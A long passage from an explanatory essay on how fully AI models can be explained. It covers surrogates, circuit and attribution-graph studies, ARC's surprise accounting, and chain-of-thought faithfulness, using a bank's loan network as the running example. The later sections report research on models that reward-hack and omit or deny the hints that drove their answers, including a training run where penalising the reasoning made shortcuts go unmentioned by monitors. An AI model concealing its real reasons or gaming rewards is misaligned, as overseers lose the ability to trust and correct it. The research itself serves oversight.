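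Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, also start from the philosophy of science but set a stricter standard. They follow Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which requires a theory to agree with everything people have observed, but not to be true about what they cannot observe. A surrogate must therefore match the black box on every recorded input, and whoever maintains it must revise it when a new record contradicts it. They do not claim that the surrogate shows how the black box really reaches its outputs, or guarantee that it will match the black box on unrecorded inputs.

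One such surrogate describes a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age classes using seven measurements. The surrogate is a set of boxes, each of which gives ranges for up to three measurements and the class that the network assigns to snails within those ranges. A program went through the 4,177 records one by one and changed the boxes whenever a record did not fit, for example by stretching a box or adding a new one. It made changes for 187 records. The final surrogate had 20 boxes and matched all the records.

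A reader cannot use the twenty boxes alone, although they may look like a short explanation that is fully correct, at least for the recorded snails. The LIME scores for each snail determine which measurements to check, and calculating these scores requires running the network on 5,000 altered copies of the snail's measurements. Much of the complexity is therefore still in the network, which the surrogate relies on each time someone looks up a snail.

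### What a simplification has to declare

Engineers can rely on the ideal gas law because they know that it becomes inaccurate at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns to liquid. Readers of a simplified explanation also need to know where it fails. Müller and colleagues list what a surrogate's documentation should specify, including which inputs the surrogate does not cover, how its makers took their measurements and what they do when a new observation contradicts it. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable the model is, which can make an uninformative explanation informative. If the bank can show that the risk score never changes by more than two points when income changes by 1,000, an applicant can safely apply her explanation to slightly different incomes. Rudin would also rename simplified explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

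For the bank's surrogate tree, a declaration might read as follows:

> This tree imitates the network's decisions. On 10,000 applications from last year, it gave the same decision as the network in 96 per cent of all cases and 91 per cent of refusals. Most of the differences concerned self-employed applicants. We have not tested it on students. In the tree, risk rises in steps, but the network's score changes gradually. The network may use inputs that do not appear in the tree.

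A loan officer who wants a general picture of the network can use this. The auditor who asks about age needs either a readable model that replaces the network or evidence about the network itself, from testing its outputs or examining its internals.

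## How fully neural networks have been explained from the inside

Examining a network's internals could show whether it uses age and what it computes from age, which agreement on outputs cannot show. Researchers have tried this mainly on language models. They choose one behaviour, look for the circuit that carries it out, and test whether the parts they found are the right ones and whether any are missing.

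### Testing a circuit by switching parts off

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences that mention two people. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. They attribute this to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word's position to another. Some of these heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

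They tested this account by knocking out heads, that is, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps information about grammar but removes information about which name is repeated. They measured performance by *F*, the raw score the model gives the right name minus the one it gives the wrong name, averaged over many sentences. For the whole model *M*, *F*(*M*) is 3.56.

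A good circuit *C* has to be faithful, complete and minimal. It is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model *M* after researchers knock out every head outside it, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small, where *F* measures performance on the task. It is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no others.

A faithful circuit can be incomplete, because a network may have more than one circuit for the same computation. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. Someone who finds only one of them has a faithful explanation but has missed half of the mechanism. In the loan network, two groups of neurons might each be able to trigger a refusal after a missed payment. If an engineer found only one group and removed it to stop missed payments from affecting decisions,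 the decisions would not change.

The test for completeness therefore damages the circuit and the model in the same way and checks whether they still behave alike. For a set *K* of heads in the circuit,

incompleteness score = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

The incompleteness score should be small for every possible *K*. Suppose each of the two identical circuits reaches 3.56 alone, and the explanation includes only one of them. If *K* is that entire circuit, removing it leaves nothing in the explanation, which then scores 0, while the model still scores 3.56 using the other circuit. The incompleteness score is the difference, 3.56.

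Redundancy also makes it harder to test for minimality, which requires every head in the explanation to be necessary. If the explanation includes both circuits, removing a head from one of them changes nothing, so the head appears unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore count a head as necessary if removing it has an effect after they have removed some other set of heads.

Their 26 heads did well on two of the criteria. The circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's performance, and every head made a difference of at least 1 per cent in the test for minimality. Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave low incompleteness scores. But when a program built sets by adding heads one by one to maximise the score, the score reached 3.09, nearly as bad as in the example of the identical circuits. Most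 of these sets combined heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

The researchers found one kind of redundancy. Knocking out all the heads that copy the name lowered performance by only 5 per cent, because other heads that do not normally do this job took over. A smaller circuit without these backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's performance, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Judging the circuits only by faithfulness, or how closely they match the model's performance, would therefore favour the less complete one.

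### Reworded prompts and other knockouts

A circuit may also work on a much narrower range of inputs than the name of its task suggests. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) took four tasks, including the one about Mary and John, and wrote variants that changed the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. They used an automatic method to find a circuit for each variant in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, then tried each circuit on other variants of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant nearly as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

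In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to recall what a particular box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. (On this scale, 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with the whole circuit knocked out.)

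Rai and colleagues also found that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. In one of the models, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. But a circuit found on a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. A researcher who read the mixed circuit as one algorithm would be wrong, and could not tell this from its faithfulness scores.

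The scores also depend on the kind of knockout. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that seemingly insignificant changes in method can strongly affect measures of faithfulness. For example, if a neuron usually outputs 10 and later layers rely on that, setting it to zero disturbs them in a way no real input would, while setting it to its average does not. Wang and colleagues found that zero knockouts gave noisy results. A circuit's faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only together with the prompts and knockouts used to measure it.

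Researchers have since described circuits in larger models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts label example sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. About 20 heads attach the class of each example to its label. About 90 later heads copy the labels whose class matches the new sentence, while about two dozen heads make the most recent label less likely.

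The researchers compared the heads they named with random heads from the same layers and repeated the tests on fresh prompts. The computation was spread thinly across many heads. Knocking out six of the heads that attach classes to labels did no more damage than knocking out six random heads nearby, so it makes little sense to ask whether any one of them is necessary. About 60 per cent of the effect of changing a class passed through the 90 copying heads. A formula for how strongly these heads attend to matching labels held for prompts with one example per class but failed on longer prompts. The account is detailed, but it covers only the sorting of sentences into two classes, which is a tiny part of what such models do.

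### Attribution graphs

The circuits above are made of the model's own parts, which often do several unrelated jobs. The method in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces many of these parts with more readable ones and explains one output at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's layers of neurons. The transcoder has millions of units called features, but only about one or two hundred are active at any word. People can label many of the features by looking at the texts that activate them. Substituting the features for the neurons produces a replacement model. The best replacement for a small research model with 18 layers predicted the same next word as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts.

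A replacement that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for an explanation, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and word, they add an error term, the difference between the neurons' real output and the transcoder's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the words it draws information from. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

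An attribution graph shows how the words of the prompt, the active features and the error terms influenced one another and the output. An error term is a node with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The model outputs Austin when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, the output changed to Sacramento.

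### Scoring a graph

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate two scores that measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors.

1. For each node, take the sizes of all incoming arrows, ignoring plus and minus signs, and scale them so that they add up to one.
2. Multiply these shares along a path to get the strength of the path. A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If *A* is the table of shares, these totals are the entries of *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, where each power covers paths that are one step longer.
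3. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the words of the prompt. The rest starts at error terms.
4. For the completeness score, find the share of each node's input that does not come directly from error terms, and average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence.

If every node gets 90 per cent of its input from words and features and 10 per cent from errors, the completeness score is 0.9. But if every path from the words to the output has five steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the influence on the output starts at the words, so the replacement score is 0.59.

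In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score 0.61. A simpler replacement, with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported an average completeness score of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters. Their transcoder determined how 360 active features were divided among the layers. With a fixed ten per layer, the replacement score was 0.577. The two papers used different models and prompts, so their figures do not measure progress between 2025 and 2026. Even with a replacement score of 0.617, about 38 per cent of the influence on the output starts at error terms.

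These scores describe full graphs, which are too large to read, so researchers remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting produces the graph with 55 nodes. Halving the graph's size lowers its completeness by another 12 points.

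A graph can have a high replacement score and still be hard to understand. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a graph made of all the model's original neurons has a score of 1.0 because nothing has been replaced and so there are no errors, but the neurons are as hard to interpret as before.

The scores also do not measure whether the features' labels are correct. When Ameisen and colleagues plotted exactly which sums activate each addition feature, they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No such plot is possible for most features, which concern subjects such as refusals or unknown people.

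### Right output, wrong steps

A replacement model can reproduce the original's output through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network built to work in several steps, each using the results of the one before. A transcoder matched the network's behaviour but represented the calculation as a sum of single steps, each taken directly from the inputs. Training favours such shortcuts because it penalises using many features, and a feature that is already active can contribute to later layers with little added penalty.

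Interventions in the original model can expose some of these errors. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on other features and the influence shown in the graphs. They also made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain of them.

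Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked its answer, B, to a feature that marks correct answers. It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention. Error terms can also hide how the model reached its output. In the graph for a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

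Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is rough and reflects the judgement of people who knew the tools well.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by five organisations, reports that other groups have replicated many of the findings on small open models. It also reports that error terms often prevent researchers from tracing important circuits. The review compares attribution graphs to execution traces, which record a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

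### Surprise accounting

None of these scores tells a researcher when an explanation is finished. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has proposed a definition of full understanding that does. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models released in January 2026, an explanation is an estimate of how well a model performs, worked out from its structure instead of from test cases. Surprise accounting then measures how much luck the explanation leaves unexplained:

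total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 20 heads in a row, or 20 bits. Suppose an engineer then finds that six of the weights are positive and proves that this guarantees all 20 answers. Each weight could just as well have been negative, so the explanation contains six bits of surprise, and the answers add no more. An engineer who only ran the network on all 20 questions and listed the results would still have 20 bits of surprise.

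ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. In the example, if one in 64 random settings of the weights would perform as well, training had to supply six bits of optimisation (2⁶ = 64), and the engineer's explanation meets the standard.

The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, reports which is the second largest, and is wrong about once in 13,000 cases. Its possible inputs fall into six regions, and within each region its output is a simple weighted difference of the two numbers. The explanation required these checks:

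- the signs of the 10 parameters, and whether four of them are larger than one in size (14 bits)
- which of the two numbers has more weight in each of four regions (4 bits)
- that the two weights agree to within one part in 2,048 in each of the other two regions (about 22 bits)

The total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation involved, because training probably had to make those weights almost equal. The analysis also predicts the error rate with a handful of calculations, whereas measuring it would take tens of thousands of test cases.

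### From 32 parameters to 432

The largest model that ARC more or less fully understood has 32 parameters and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. The next largest model that the researchers put substantial effort into has 432 parameters and finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They were unable to understand it as fully.

Researchers at ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the model's 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far. They extended the same idea to build, by hand, a network that does the task with 99 per cent accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, and they had not dealt with the errors in their approximations. They could no longer practically check every region of inputs, as they had for the smallest model, because the number of regions grows exponentially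 with the number of steps in the calculation. ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough to estimate this model's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs, and fully understanding the model would be harder still.

For comparison, a loan network with six inputs and one layer of 50 neurons has 401 parameters. It may be easier to explain than the 432-parameter model, which applies its weights ten times in a row and so performs a much deeper calculation. But a small number of parameters is not enough on its own to make a full explanation feasible.

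### Compact proofs

Estimates of a model's performance can be wrong, so a stricter approach, called compact proofs, requires an explanation to help prove that the model performs at least at a certain level. An explanation is better if the proof is shorter and the guaranteed level is closer to the model's actual performance.

Suppose a network has 30 yes-or-no inputs and the bank wants to prove how often it follows the lending rules. Without any understanding of the network, the bank has to run it on all of the roughly one billion input combinations. If an engineer shows from the weights that 20 of the inputs can never affect the decision, the bank only has to run it on the 1,024 combinations of the other 10.

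If those 20 inputs have small effects instead of none, the proof must assume they always push in the worst direction. A network that follows the rules in 97 per cent of cases might then be guaranteed to do so in only 80 per cent. A weak guarantee shows that the explanation leaves out effects that could matter. If the proof is long, the engineer has found little structure in the network.

### Full understanding or useful insight

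These results have divided researchers over what to aim for. ARC argues that the field has invested too much in partly understanding enormously complex models and too little in fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so fully understanding a language model would require being able to explain networks like the ones in that collection. Fully explaining a model with billions of parameters is out of reach as long as networks with a few hundred are still difficult to explain.

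Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, which has produced medicines without a complete account of any organism. They expect researchers to need a patchwork of tools and theories at different levels, including careful observation of behaviour. They think existing tools are good enough to answer many important questions.

The circuit in GPT-2 small is a modest example of such practical value. Because it relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the other name as well would cause errors. When they did this, the model favoured the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. They admit that someone who didn't know the circuit could still have found sentences that cause these errors.

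The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are asking different questions. Partial understanding is enough to show that a mechanism exists. If an engineer finds neurons in the loan network that raise the risk score with age, and changing them changes decisions, the auditor knows that the network uses age, even if no one understands the rest of it. But if the engineer finds no such neurons, a graph that gets more than a third of its influence from error terms is weak evidence that none exist. Ruling out a mechanism requires much closer to full understanding, at least of every part that could affect the decision in question.

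### Explanations that no person reads

The proofs about short explanations suggest that a full explanation of a complicated model might also be too long for anyone to follow. ARC is therefore looking for an automatic procedure that takes a model's weights and estimates whatever quantity someone wants to know. It calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". Ameisen and colleagues also suggest in passing that it may eventually be enough for AI systems, rather than people, to interpret the features.

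Such a procedure would be most useful for failures too rare for the auditor to find by testing random pairs of applications. A program that worked from the weights might estimate that age changes the decision in one pair in ten million. The auditor would need a reason to trust the program, such as a record of accurate estimates on networks where the failures were common enough to count. The applicant would gain little from the estimate, because it would not tell her why the bank refused her or what she could change.

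## Are the reasons a language model writes correct and complete?

Circuits and attribution graphs are tools for specialists, and most people who use a language model see only the reasons that the model itself writes. If the bank asked a language model for a decision with reasons, the loan officer might read that the applicant's missed payments and large debts make a default likely. That explanation could be wrong about the debts, or leave out her age even if it affected the decision.

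### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so reasoning written before the decision can affect it. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, often in a separate section, before a shorter answer. In a long calculation, the chain can hold intermediate results that the model needs later.

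A justification written after a decision cannot have affected that decision, but it may still state the cause correctly.

Reasons that a model writes before its answer do not necessarily influence that answer. A chain of thought can consist of post-hoc reasoning, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines as steps that rationalize a predetermined answer. If the applicant's age makes the model likely to refuse before it writes anything, the chain of thought may contain only acceptable-sounding reasons for refusing.

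### The hint test

Nobody knows all the causes of a language model's answer, so researchers introduce a known cause and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses this test.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Choose a wrong option at random, say D, and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is D.
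3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to D, which suggests that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of influenced cases in which the chain acknowledges the hint. Researchers usually call this faithfulness, but it mainly measures completeness with respect to one known cause. A chain can omit the professor without containing a false statement, and it can be wrong about everything else even if it mentions the professor.

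Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these shifted language models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint influenced an answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

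### Results for newer models

Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size.

The rates also depend on how the chains are judged. Young used two methods. In one, a language model judged whether the chain relied on the hint. The other first searched the chain for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

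| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

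Almost every chain in the second row seems to mention the professor, but by the stricter count only about half rely on the professor's opinion. A chain can report the opinion and then give other reasons for the same answer, so a reader would not learn that the opinion determined the answer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young thinks the difference is probably due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The higher rates in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that chains of thought have become more complete.

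Whether a model's stated reasons are complete can also depend on what influenced its answer. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logical puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. So even if a model usually reports hints from professors and answer keys, an auditor can't infer how often its reasoning would mention an applicant's age.

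People who read only the final answer get an even less complete explanation. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning chains but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

In many current uses, a language model searches emails or documents before it answers, so text the user never typed may influence the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters on questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such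 as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

To count, a chain of thought had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. Every model's chains did this less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points across models. They also did it less often when the model had to infer the preference.

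To find how often a preference shapes an answer without any record, Gema and colleagues combine two rates:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose chain records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those have a record, 30 per cent of all answers follow it without a record. In the experiment, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the preference, depending on how the models received the evidence. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help and changed the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points for any model.

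Suppose a loan officer who dislikes lending to restaurants asks a language model for a recommendation on a restaurant's loan application. If he states his view in the request, the model's reasoning may well mention that it took his view into account. The reasoning is less likely to mention this if the model finds the view in his old emails, and he may then mistake the recommendation for an independent opinion.

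### False reasons without a hint

Real prompts seldom contain planted answers like those in the hint test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead uses pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asked separately. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. The paper gives preliminary evidence that a bias towards yes or no causes this. If so, the chain of thought is incorrect as well as incomplete, because it presents a comparison of X and Y as the reason for an answer that the bias produced.

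Such cases made up up to 13 per cent for some commercial models, but 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The last figure is compatible with Anthropic's test, in which the same model's chains omitted 75 per cent of influential hints, because that test counts only cases in which an outside influence has already changed the answer. The paired questions include many that a model can answer correctly without such an influence. A model's chains can therefore be sound on most ordinary questions and still omit most improper influences when they occur.

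### When a penalty falls on the reasoning

Training can make chains of thought less complete. Developers reward models for succeeding at tasks, and some models learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where following a hint earned a reward, the models used the hints more, but their chains of thought mentioned using them less than 2 per cent of the time.

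Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions.

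Someone who monitored this model by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. If we treat the 26 per cent as a rise in the number of shortcuts, 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the silent ones would have risen from 112 to about 459.

A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training reinforces either change. Rewarding a model for how its explanation reads can therefore make the explanation less complete while the behaviour it should describe stays the same or gets worse. If the bank penalized its language model for every letter that mentioned age, the letters might stop mentioning age while the decisions still depended on it. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

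Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn that developers who rely on the hint test may train models to mention hints rather than to describe what decided the answer.

### Does the text describe the computation?

Some researchers conclude from hint tests that a chain of thought does not explain a model's computation. The computation runs through many parts of the network at once, while the chain is a single line of argument. Attribution graphs can sometimes show that a model did not carry out the steps it wrote, but each graph covers only one prompt and leaves out much of the computation.

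Zaman and Srivastava reply that omitting a hint makes an explanation incomplete, as any short account of such a computation will be, but does not prove that the rest is false. With three small models, they first reproduced the usual result, in which at least 80 per cent of the chains omitted the influential hint. They then replaced these chains with three dots, which changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings and 60 per cent in one, so those chains had contributed to the answers. They also found that a chain can carry part of a hint's effect without naming it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write down only the facts that favour D, which might then lead it to answer D. The chain would correctly show the last part of the process but not why the model selected those facts.

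Their other argument is weaker. They generated many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90 per cent, which they take as a sign that single chains are merely incomplete. But if each chain has only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it about 89 per cent of the time. A loan officer reads only one chain, which would usually omit the hint. For the other two models the chance stayed below 50 per cent, and for hints hidden in data or formatting, generating more chains hardly raised it.

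Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading chains of thought can reveal an intent to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and that developers should take care to preserve this opportunity. A monitor can be useful without a complete explanation if the chain contains enough to raise suspicion. This is most plausible when the model cannot do the task without writing out the steps.

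Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, provide some of the best evidence on difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its chain, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the final answer was then wrong, they counted the error as carried through. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google:

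| Questions | Accuracy without planted errors | Errors carried through |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics questions had different kinds of error from the others, but this does not explain the pattern. When Jia and Mu put wrong numbers into harder arithmetic problems, the model carried 64.5 per cent of them through. On the easy mathematics questions, it mostly reached the right answer despite the error, so the written steps could not have determined those answers.

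The result supports the view that chains matter more on hard tasks, but it has two limits. A model that finds a question hard is also worse at recognizing a wrong step, so it may follow a planted error even if it did not need to write out the steps. The test also shows only that the text affects the answer, not that it describes every other influence on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates these properties. Information can reach the answer both through the chain and directly from the prompt, so a chain can be necessary for the answer and still omit something important in the prompt.

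A language model can probably make a loan decision based on six inputs without writing anything, so its written reasons deserve less trust than the steps of a long calculation. Fewer tasks may need written steps in future. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which allows it to reason outside the usual written sequence.

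### Asking the model about itself

A user who doubts an explanation can ask the model what influenced its answer. To test the reply, researchers can again plant the influence so that they know what it is. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts directly into a model's chain of thought. One said to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. Others gave an outrageous reason, such as hatred of humans. The inserted thoughts changed the answers, but the models did not disclose them as the reason for the omissions.

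Replies can be false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although a hint had demonstrably affected their answer.

Language models have some usable information about themselves. Young cites research showing that they can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Jia and Mu trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, and these predicted well above chance whether the model would ignore, correct or follow a planted error. But information inside a network may not appear in the text it writes, and a model that can predict its own accuracy may still be unable to report why it gave a particular answer.

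The bank can adapt the hint test to age, the cause its auditor cares about. It submits each application several times, then changes only the age and submits it several times again. If decisions differ more between ages than between identical submissions, age affects them. The bank can then count how many of the written reasons mention age.

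## How an accurate explanation can still mislead

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant and sends her a letter with three true statements about how the loan network scored her. Missed payments raised her risk score more than any other input, her other open loans also raised it, and her income lowered it. Because the letter does not mention her age, she concludes that it did not affect her score. She also concludes that the bank will approve her once she pays off the other loans. Both conclusions are false, because her age also raised the score and her missed payments are enough to keep it above the limit.

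An explanation is misleading if it leads a reasonable user to a false conclusion that matters to the decision, even if its statements are true. Whether it misleads therefore depends partly on the reader. An engineer who knows that the bank's letters name only three inputs would not conclude anything about age from this letter.

### Perfect fidelity and a forbidden feature

The most serious false conclusion people can draw from an accurate explanation may be that the model is fit to use. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) call an explanation misleading if people who see it judge the model differently from people who see the model itself. They prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still be misleading.

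The proof uses two features that always have the same value, a permitted one that users accept and a forbidden one that they object to. The model outputs 1 whenever the forbidden feature is zero or more. The explanation applies the same test to the permitted feature, so its output always matches the model's.

Postcode can stand in for race in this way. Suppose a town has two postcodes, North and South, and a lender's network uses race, approving every white applicant and refusing every black one. If 500 white people from North and 500 black people from South apply, the rule "approve North, refuse South" matches all 1,000 decisions. A reader would conclude that the network uses postcode, but it would still refuse a black applicant who moved from South to North. ProPublica's model of COMPAS may also have used a different feature from COMPAS itself.

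Real postcodes are more mixed. If 25 of the 500 applicants in each postcode belong to the other group, the rule matches 950 of the 1,000 decisions, so its fidelity is 95 per cent. It is wrong about the 25 black applicants from North and the 25 white applicants from South, and only those 50 decisions could show that race matters and postcode does not.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a limit on how much fidelity an explanation must lose by leaving out the forbidden features:

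disagreement with the model ≤ *d* + 2*r* + *a*

Here *d* is the disagreement of the best explanation allowed to use any feature, and *r* is the disagreement of the best model that uses only permitted features. *a* is the extra disagreement from explaining that second model without the forbidden features. In the mixed town, *d* and *a* are zero and *r* is 5 per cent, so the limit is 10 per cent, and the postcode rule does better. The more accurately a forbidden feature can be reconstructed from permitted ones, the less we can tell from fidelity whether a model uses it.

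### Law students judge a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested the effect on 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. The students looked at 37 features of defendants. They most wanted a model to ignore race and gender, and to use past jail time and past failures to appear in court.

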